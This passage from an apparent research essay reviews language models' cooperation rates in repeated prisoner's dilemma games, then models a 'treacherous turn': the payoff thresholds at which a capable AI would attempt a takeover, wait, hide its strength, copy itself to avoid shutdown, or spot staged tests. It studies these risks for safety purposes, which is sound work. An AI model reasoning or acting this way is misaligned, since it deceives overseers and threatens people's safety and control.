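| OpenAI "mini" models, older to newer | GPT-4o at 50.3%, GPT-4.1 at 38.5%, GPT-5 at 6.3% |
| OpenAI "nano" models, older to newer | GPT-4.1 at 15.1%, GPT-5 at 1.5% |
| OpenAI larger models, older to newer | GPT-4.1 at 53.7%, GPT-5.3 at 23.0%, GPT-5.4 at 48.4% |
| Google "Flash" models, older to newer | Gemini 2.0 at 8.3%, 2.5 at 28.5%, 3 at 56.8% |
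| Google "Pro" models, older to newer | Gemini 3 at 56.2%, 3.1 at 35.7% |

Cooperation rose in Google's Flash models and fell in OpenAI's small models, although both companies were presumably making their models more capable. In OpenAI's larger models, it fell and then recovered. Affonso found much smaller differences in games that test strategic thinking, such as guessing what others will guess. So a model that is good at games in general may cooperate often or hardly ever.

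Giving a model time to reason had little effect on how often it cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 39.8% of choices without extended thinking and 39.3% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5% without it and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated somewhat more than DeepSeek's standard model V3, at 36.6% compared with 31.0%. These are averages over all the rounds, so reasoning could have raised cooperation early in the game and lowered it at the end without changing the overall figure much.

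Anthropic's larger models seem to be the best example of cooperation increasing with capability. From round two onwards, Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 37% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 68%, but part of this gap comes from the experiment's design. Haiku 4.5 played mostly against other models, which had just cooperated in about half of cases, while Opus 4.6 faced only fixed strategies, which had just cooperated in 72% of cases. If Haiku 4.5 had kept its own response rates but met opponents as cooperative as those of Opus 4.6, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time, cutting the gap from 31 percentage points to 17.

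This correction may remove too much, because a player influences how its opponents behave. If Opus 4.6 got more cooperation by being more cooperative, the calculation removes some of the effect of its own behavior. Having Haiku and Opus play the same opponents would solve the problem.

The decline among OpenAI's small models doesn't have this weakness, since they all took part in the same version of the experiment. GPT-5 mini cooperated about one eighth as often as GPT-4o mini and defected about 1.9 times as often. Affonso overstates the effect on users when he warns that replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini would give them a model that defects 33 times as often. The factor of 33 is the fall in cooperation from GPT-4o mini to the even smaller GPT-5 Nano.

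Training is a more likely explanation than capability. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's larger models may behave alike because of constitutional AI, the company's method of training a model to follow a written set of principles. His data can't confirm this, because the developers' models differ in many other ways. Whatever the cause, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 could all sustain cooperation for most of a game but behaved differently from one another in the last round. This makes it unlikely that a capable model will inevitably stop cooperating once it sees that no further interaction remains.

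### A last round that nobody announced

Cooperation in a last round means little if the players don't know it is the last. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, found this problem in their own work. Their benchmark included a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which two models could exchange promises before choosing. The first version of the paper described a game of uncertain length with a known maximum, and compared the models' play with the predictions of backward induction.

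A check of the raw transcripts showed that every game lasted exactly 15 rounds and that the models were told nothing about the length. The prompt gave only the current round number. A player who doesn't know when the game will end can have a selfish reason to cooperate in round 15, since there might be a round 16. The models cooperated in 89 to 95% of their valid answers up to the end, but this isn't evidence that they would cooperate if they knew no future interaction remained.

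Another error had the opposite effect. The experimenters had limited the length of each response, and some reasoning models reached the limit before giving an answer. The software recorded these missing answers as defections. This happened in 1,498 of 1,920 choices by Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cooperation seemed to fall to 76% in the uncorrected data, largely because of the missing answers. A reader could easily have mistaken the drop for models defecting as the end approached.

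Neither error seems to affect the ten-round results above. Affonso told the models the total number of rounds and excluded answers his software could not read, which were less than 1% of each model's answers. GPT-5 Nano's constant defection is therefore unlikely to be a recording error.

The audit also shows how much wording can matter. In a bluffing game, Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the same incentives in three ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed in about 58 to 59% of the relevant cases with all three descriptions. GPT-4o mini bluffed in 8% of cases when the game came with a story and in 65 to 67% when it came as a formal or bare set of rules. The story version also differed from the other two in using the word "bluff" and in not displaying the range of allowed claims in each round.

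GPT-4o mini is also the model that cooperated when matches had a 75% chance of ending. In the tournament with a 10% chance of ending, it almost always cooperated after both players had done so. In Affonso's games, it cooperated only 67% of the time after the opponent had cooperated. These results are compatible because the games, opponents and prompts all differed, but neither measures the model's general willingness to cooperate.

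### Points, textbooks and belief

Human players in these experiments earn real money, so repaying a partner when no further interaction follows costs them money. A model receives only a number in its next prompt. Gao and Raffo left out the payments that people had received because, they write, models need no incentive to play. As a result, nobody knows how much losing 2 points matters to a model. Claude Opus 4.6 may cooperate in the last round because it cares about the partner, because it follows a norm, or because the points don't matter to it. Gemini 3 Pro may defect because it wants the points or because it assumes that the person who set up the game wants it to win points.

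The games are also familiar. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are standard, and books and papers about the games usually explain that a rational player defects in the last round. Many also describe how Tit for Tat won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organized around 1980. A model could have learned either lesson from its training text. Even with the options renamed J and F, a model could recognize a game from its payoffs.

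Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorization can't explain their results, because the models faced unpredictable opponents and an uncertain end, and because models that were presumably trained on the same literature played differently. This is good evidence that the models weren't replaying a memorized match, but they could still have been following a memorized rule, such as "defect if the game will probably end soon", which needs very little adaptation to the situation. Gemini's explanations mention Tit for Tat by name. A person who learned such a rule from a textbook would still be cooperating strategically by following it. But a model that recognizes the textbook problem might behave differently when the same incentives appear in an unfamiliar form.

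Finally, a model told that round ten is the last may not believe it, since people also test models with invented scenarios. Neither Payne and Alloui-Cros nor Affonso checked what the models believed. Even a model that accepts that the game is over may expect someone to read the transcript and retrain or replace it because of what it did. It would then still have a selfish reason to cooperate. These games can't remove that reason, and it might be missing at a real decisive moment.

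A better experiment would give the same model the same nine-round history in every game and change only whether the prompt says that round ten is the last or that the game will probably continue. The model would move second, after seeing its partner cooperate, as in the experiment by Reuben and Suetens. The difference between the two conditions would show how much of the model's cooperation depends on the stated future. A model that cooperated equally in both might still be indifferent to points, so the experimenter would also need to show that by cooperating it gives up something it otherwise tries to get.

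## An AI system that no longer needs human goodwill

When a laboratory game ends, neither player can take anything more from the other. A very capable AI system might face a different kind of ending, in which it could take what it wants from people and keep it. The pessimistic argument about what it would then do has four steps:

1. The system cooperates with people only because it expects to gain more that way than by working against them.
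2. As it becomes more capable, it needs people less and less, and becomes more likely to win a conflict with them.
3. At some point, the decisive moment, it would lose nothing that matters to it if people stopped cooperating.
4. From then on it has no reason to cooperate, so it stops.

The first premise is the conditional-reciprocity hypothesis applied to machines, and the evidence for it is mixed. Some capable language models stopped cooperating in an announced last round, while others continued. The more able truck drivers repaid strangers who could do nothing more for them. The second and third premises are about power, which none of these games varied.

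### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form, the "treacherous turn", in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagined researchers who test a system in a sealed environment, find that it cooperates more reliably as it gets smarter, and conclude that they can safely release it. But the system cooperates only because it is weak. Once it is strong enough, it attacks without warning and starts to reshape the world to suit its own goals.

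The researchers' mistake is understandable. Among weak systems, smarter ones may be safer because they make fewer blunders. Bostrom argues that this trend can reverse, and a record that ends before the reversal contains no sign of it.

*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, distinguishes a system's ability to take what it wants by force from its ability to resist people who try to shut it down or change its goals. A system could gain the second ability long before the first, for instance by copying itself to computers its developer doesn't control. It could cooperate for years without any plan to stop, because it had no better option, and then stop when one appeared. A shorter entry by the contributor plex and others describes the system as having pretended all along to share people's aims, but the argument doesn't require pretense.

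### When a takeover attempt pays

Suppose that an attempt to take over succeeds with probability p. Success is worth G to the system and failure costs it L. Either way, the system gives up V, the value to it of continued cooperation with people. It does better to attempt a takeover if

pG − (1 − p)L > V

which is the same as

p > (V + L) / (G + L)

Suppose an AI system would gain 100 (G) if it defected against humans and succeeded, lose 50 (L) if it defected and failed, and gain 20 (V) if it kept cooperating. Defecting has the higher expected value only if its chance of success is above 0.47. If the system no longer benefits from human goodwill, so that V falls to 0, a chance above 0.33 is enough.

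| What the system expects from not attacking | V | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation worth as much as a takeover | 100 | 100% |
| Some benefit from cooperation | 20 | 47% |
| Nothing (the decisive moment) | 0 | 33% |
| A loss as bad as a failed attempt | −50 | Any chance at all |

A takeover attempt doesn't have to come at the decisive moment. A system with a V of 20 and a 60% chance of success would attack while it still benefited from people. A system with a V of 0 and a 20% chance would not attack, though it might stop helping.

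Greater capability raises p, and it lowers V if the system learns to do for itself what people used to do for it. It may also lower L, because a system with hidden backup copies loses less when an attempt fails. With L at 10 and V at 0, a 9% chance of success would be enough.

The last row of the table may be closer to the present legal position than it looks. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out that AI companies own their systems and may delete or retrain them at will. They are concerned with systems that can plan strategically and whose goals partly conflict with people's. If such a system expects its owner to replace it anyway, further punishment cannot deter it, because it has nothing left to lose.

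Even when an attempt is already worthwhile, a system may do better by waiting. At a 50% chance of success, an attempt is worth 25, slightly more than a V of 20. If the chance will be 90% next year, an attempt then is worth 85. Suppose people shut the system down before then with probability s, a loss of 50 to the system. If we ignore anything the system gains from cooperating during the year, waiting is worth 85(1 − s) − 50s, which is more than 25 if s is below 44%. A patient system could therefore go on behaving well after it had reason to attack.

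### Why good behavior is weak evidence

Suppose an observer thinks that a system is equally likely to be a strategic or a non-strategic cooperator. Before the decisive moment, both kinds behave well. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is non-strategic after a good record is

(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

A record of good behavior is evidence that an AI system is not careless or openly hostile. But however long the record, it doesn't help to distinguish a system that would keep cooperating once it no longer needed human goodwill from one that would stop.

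The observer could learn more from a clean record if strategic cooperators sometimes slipped. If they gave themselves away in one task out of 100, only 37% would have a clean record after 100 tasks, and the observer could raise the probability of non-strategic cooperation from 50% to 73%. If they slipped once in 10,000 tasks, the same record would raise it to just over 50%. The observer therefore learns less from a clean record when the system is more capable.

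Asking the system what it intends would not help much either. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon considers whether a state could avoid war by asking a rival which demands it would fight over. If the rival can give any answer without penalty, it will say whatever gets it the best treatment, so the state learns nothing from the answer, even when it is true. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. The German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings hardly changed German leaders' minds. An AI system that sincerely promised lasting cooperation would be hard to believe for the same reason.

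People could instead stage a false decisive moment and see what the system does. A strategic cooperator would attack if it thought the moment was real but behave well if it recognized the test, so passing is much weaker evidence than failing. If strategic systems recognize 90% of such tests, one pass raises the probability that a system's cooperation is non-strategic only from 50% to 53%. Ten passes would raise it to 74% if a strategic system had an independent 90% chance of recognizing each test. But a system that recognizes one test will probably recognize others like it, so the true figure would be lower.

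### Why people might act first

If people can see the decisive moment coming, they have a reason to act before it arrives. Fearon asks why rational states fight when war destroys part of what they are fighting over. Salib and Goldstein apply this question to people and AI systems. In one of their examples, a conflict would destroy a fifth of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40% of the total from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than that.

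Fearon's two explanations for war are that states hide information from each other and that they cannot bind themselves to keep agreements. The second matters most when power is shifting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power can lead to war even if both sides know everything about each other.

A simple example with two years of equal value shows how. Each year there is one unit of resources to divide. People would have an 80% chance of winning a conflict this year but only a 20% chance next year, and a conflict destroys a fifth of the resources in both years. If people fight now, they can expect

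2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.28

units. If they wait, the most that the AI system can give them this year is everything, or 1 unit. Next year, the system needs to offer them only what they could get by fighting, which is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.16 units, and people do better to fight.

Fighting now leaves both sides worse off than a binding agreement would. The system can expect only 0.32 units from a conflict now. If it could bind itself to giving people 0.3 units next year, it could give them everything this year and still have 0.7 left, while people would get 1.3. But nobody could hold it to that promise next year. If people's chance of winning fell only to 50%, waiting would be worth up to 1.4 units to them, so they would have no need to fight. A slower shift in power therefore makes peace easier, even if both sides know where the shift is heading.

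For people, acting first could mean switching the system off or retraining it, which is easy while the system is weak. People are most tempted to do so then, although they would lose a useful system that might never have turned on them. A strategic system would anticipate this. With the earlier payoffs, a 29% chance that people will shut it down lowers V from 20 to about 0. The risk of a shutdown can thus have the same effect on the system's decision as no longer needing people.

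Hidden information makes the timing more dangerous. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side about a 50 percent chance if it attacked immediately. As Fearon explains, Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake without revealing plans it needed to keep secret to have that chance. An AI system that had become stronger than people realized would also have reason to hide its strength, since people might shut it down if they found out.

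Other states may also want to act first. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to states that fear a rival is about to build a superintelligent system. Fearon and Powell treat a state as a single decision-maker, and Salib and Goldstein treat humanity the same way. But a company that profits from a system may want to keep it running long after a united humanity would have stopped it.

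### Values that make cooperation an end in itself

The most direct objection to the first premise is that a system might cooperate because it cares about people or thinks it ought to. In the model, harming people then costs the system an extra amount C whether or not the attempt succeeds, and it attacks only if

p > (V + C + L) / (G + L)

With V at 0, a C of 40 raises the chance of success the system needs before attacking from 33% to 60%. If its chance of success keeps rising, this only postpones an attack. To prevent one altogether, C must be at least 100, as large as everything the system could gain. The truck drivers' generosity doesn't show that concern can be this strong, since repaying a stranger cost them $5 at most.

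A system that followed a rule against harming people, without weighing the rule against gains, would not attack at any value of p. Such a rule, or a strong enough concern for people, would still hold at the decisive moment because neither depends on what people can still do for the system. It is difficult to give a system such values and to know that it has them.

A system could also care about people without being willing to cooperate with them. It might judge them incompetent to run their own affairs and take over for their benefit. More able students cooperated less with partners they knew to be less able, apparently more from distrust than from a wish to exploit them. If a system distrusted people in this way, caring more about them would not stop it from taking over, and might even encourage it to.

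### An uncertain date and other observers

Players in a repeated game may keep cooperating because they do not know which round is the last. An AI system might be similarly unsure when its decisive moment had come, but unlike those players, who do not control when the game ends, it chooses when to act. It can wait until it is sure enough, and p already includes any remaining doubt about its strength.

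The system might still hold back if it suspects that an apparently perfect opportunity is a test. Suppose an attack would succeed 90% of the time if the opportunity were real and always fail in a test. When V is 20, the system is deterred if it thinks there is at least a 48% chance that it is being tested. When V is 0, that chance must be at least 63%. Frequent, realistic tests could therefore discourage an attack even if they never revealed the system's motives. This postpones the problem until the system can tell a test from a real opportunity.

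Others may also be watching, such as foreign governments or other AI systems. If they would stop trading with a system that had betrayed people, the system would have a selfish reason to cooperate even after people had nothing to offer. Losing trade worth 30 would raise the chance of success it needs from 33% to 53%. The threat would work only if the observers survived the takeover, remained useful to the system and learned what it had done.

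Observers would also have to disapprove of what the system did to people. Other AI systems might prefer a share of the gains to punishing the attacker, and copies of the same system might not count as separate observers. Concern for reputation can even encourage conflict. Fearon notes that a state may fight a costly war because a compromise would make it look weak to others. Observers therefore help after the decisive moment only if they disapprove and are strong enough to influence the system. If the system outgrows them too, they no longer protect people.

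### Keeping people worth trading with

Salib and Goldstein challenge the second premise, that a more capable system must need people less. They would give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations already can. Without such rights, they argue, both sides face a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs (the AI system's come first):

| | People attack | People ignore the AI system |
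|---|---|---|
| **AI system attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI system ignores people** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

For people, attacking includes shutting the system down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An earlier abstract of *AI Rights for Human Safety* stated that the two sides "will be trapped" in this dilemma by default, but the published article calls this likely. The article also acknowledges that other games might describe the situation, including some in which attacking is not always the better choice.

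A right not to be shut down would be a weaker remedy. It gives the system something only by taking it from people, so people would be tempted to withdraw the right. It may also be impossible to set at a useful level. If attacking a passive opponent earned 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give the system at least 1,000 to keep it from attacking. They would then have less than 3,000, so they would do better to leave the system alone, and the system would then attack.

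Trade can make both sides better off. In the paper's example, each exchange has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 if nobody enforces it. A court that awards damages removes the gain from cheating, so both sides keep their word and earn 3. A court could enforce a contract to supply computing power in return for a vaccine, but it couldn't enforce an agreement not to destroy the other side, because after a breach there might be no court left. After 1,667 such exchanges, each side would have earned 5,001 points, more than it would have earned by attacking.

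As Salib and Goldstein note, this works only if the number of exchanges has no fixed limit. Their model also gives an attacker a total payoff of 5,000 no matter how long the trade has lasted. An attacker that kept its earlier earnings would compare 5,000 only with the value of the remaining trade, and would attack once fewer than 1,667 exchanges remained. If both sides could foresee that point, each would have reason to attack first.

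They ignore discounting, and write that including it would generally just mean more exchanges are needed. But with a continuation probability of δ, endless trade is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only when δ is at least 0.9994. At a δ of 0.999, it is worth 3,000, and no number of exchanges can raise that to 5,000. The payoffs are only illustrations, but they show how sensitive the result is to a small chance that trade will end.

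Trust remains a problem even when trade is worth more than attacking, because each side does better to attack if it expects the other to. If trade is worth 5,001 points in total, each side must be 99.9% sure that the other will trade. At 6,000 points, a 50% chance is enough. One argument for granting rights early, before systems are dangerous, is that it would show that people intend to cooperate.

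### Would people still have something to sell?

Salib and Goldstein argue that human labor could remain valuable to AI systems because of comparative advantage, though some commentators expect it to lose all value. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost work. She is better off paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. An AI system short of computer chips might likewise pay people to maintain its machines, even if it could do the work better itself, and use the chips it saved for something it valued more.

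Whether a system that no longer needs human goodwill would hire people or take from them depends on what it is short of. People don't need advanced chips to live, but they do need energy. A system short of energy would do better to take people's supply than to hire them. Greater capability doesn't settle the matter, since a more capable system might also find new sources of energy.

Comparative advantage can keep V above zero at any level of capability, in which case the decisive moment never arrives. But a positive V is not enough to prevent a takeover. With G at 100 and L at 50, a system with a 90% chance of success would attack unless V was at least 85. After attacking, it might keep people's labor by forcing them to work. Salib and Goldstein assume that people might exploit AI systems in this way under weak legal protections, but in their model of trade, an attack ends all exchange.

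There is evidence that trade reduces violence between people. In India, cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less conflict between the two groups. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in neither case could one side expect to stop needing the other.

Another objection, familiar from the realist school of international relations, is that the powerful obey law only when it suits them. Salib and Goldstein reply that law still shapes what judges, police and companies do, and that it can help each side predict what the other will do. This reply applies better before the decisive moment, while people still run the courts.

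The authors concede that cooperation is impossible with a system that could attack with almost no loss to itself and had no use for trade, and that rights might only delay a conflict and make it worse if a moderately powerful system used its earnings to become unbeatable. To prevent this, they would ban systems from improving themselves without human oversight, require them to disclose how they use computing power, and base penalties on how much a violation helped a system gain power. If such rules worked, they would keep systems from becoming unbeatable for as long as people could enforce them.

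Salib and Goldstein also suggest an emergency mechanism that would cripple the production of advanced chips after a takeover, with only modest losses for people. If this halved the value of a takeover, a system with a V of 0 would need a 50% chance of success to attack, instead of 33%. A system certain to win would still attack unless the mechanism destroyed the takeover's entire value. The threat doesn't rely on goodwill, so it could still deter a system that no longer needs people, but not one that can disable the mechanism.

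The paper's response to the danger of granting AI systems rights too early is that people would unite to override those rights if the systems did something frightening. That reassures people, but it gives a system a reason to doubt that its rights will last, which lowers the value it places on future trade.

### Deals with AI systems

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 would have developers make deals with AI systems directly, without waiting for new laws. A developer might offer a system computing power, or a promise not to delete it, in return for honest work or for revealing that its goals differ from the developer's. What such a deal would have to offer depends on how strong the system already is. With G at 100 and L at 50, keeping it from attacking would take these payments:

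| Chance of success | Value of an attempt | Payment needed if V is 20 | Payment needed if V is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −20 | None | None |
| 50% | 25 | 5 | 25 |
| 90% | 85 | 65 | 85 |
| 100% | 100 | 80 | 100 |

Persuading a strong system not to attack therefore requires humans to concede as much as they would by surrendering. Delaying the concessions would not help, because a system past its decisive moment would by definition have no use for them.

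A weak system that expects its developer to replace it has more reason to make a deal. Suppose it has a 20% chance of surviving unnoticed until an attempt is worth 85, and an 80% chance of being replaced, which it values at −50. The expected value of hiding is then 0.2 × 85 − 0.8 × 50 = −23. It would do better to reveal its goals now in exchange for a deal that left it no worse off. People would learn those goals before the decisive moment, so the deal would not need to hold afterward. What they learned might also help them with later, stronger systems.

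The system would still have to believe the developer's promises, and Salib and Goldstein point out that under current law owners can break such promises without penalty. If the developer paid for every confession, a system with no hostile goals might make up a confession to collect the reward, so the developer should pay only for information it can check.

A system might also promise to treat people well once it no longer needs them. People could give it something in return today, but they could not enforce the promise later. The system would keep it only if it still wanted to, and people could not tell from its good behavior while it needed them whether it would still want to.
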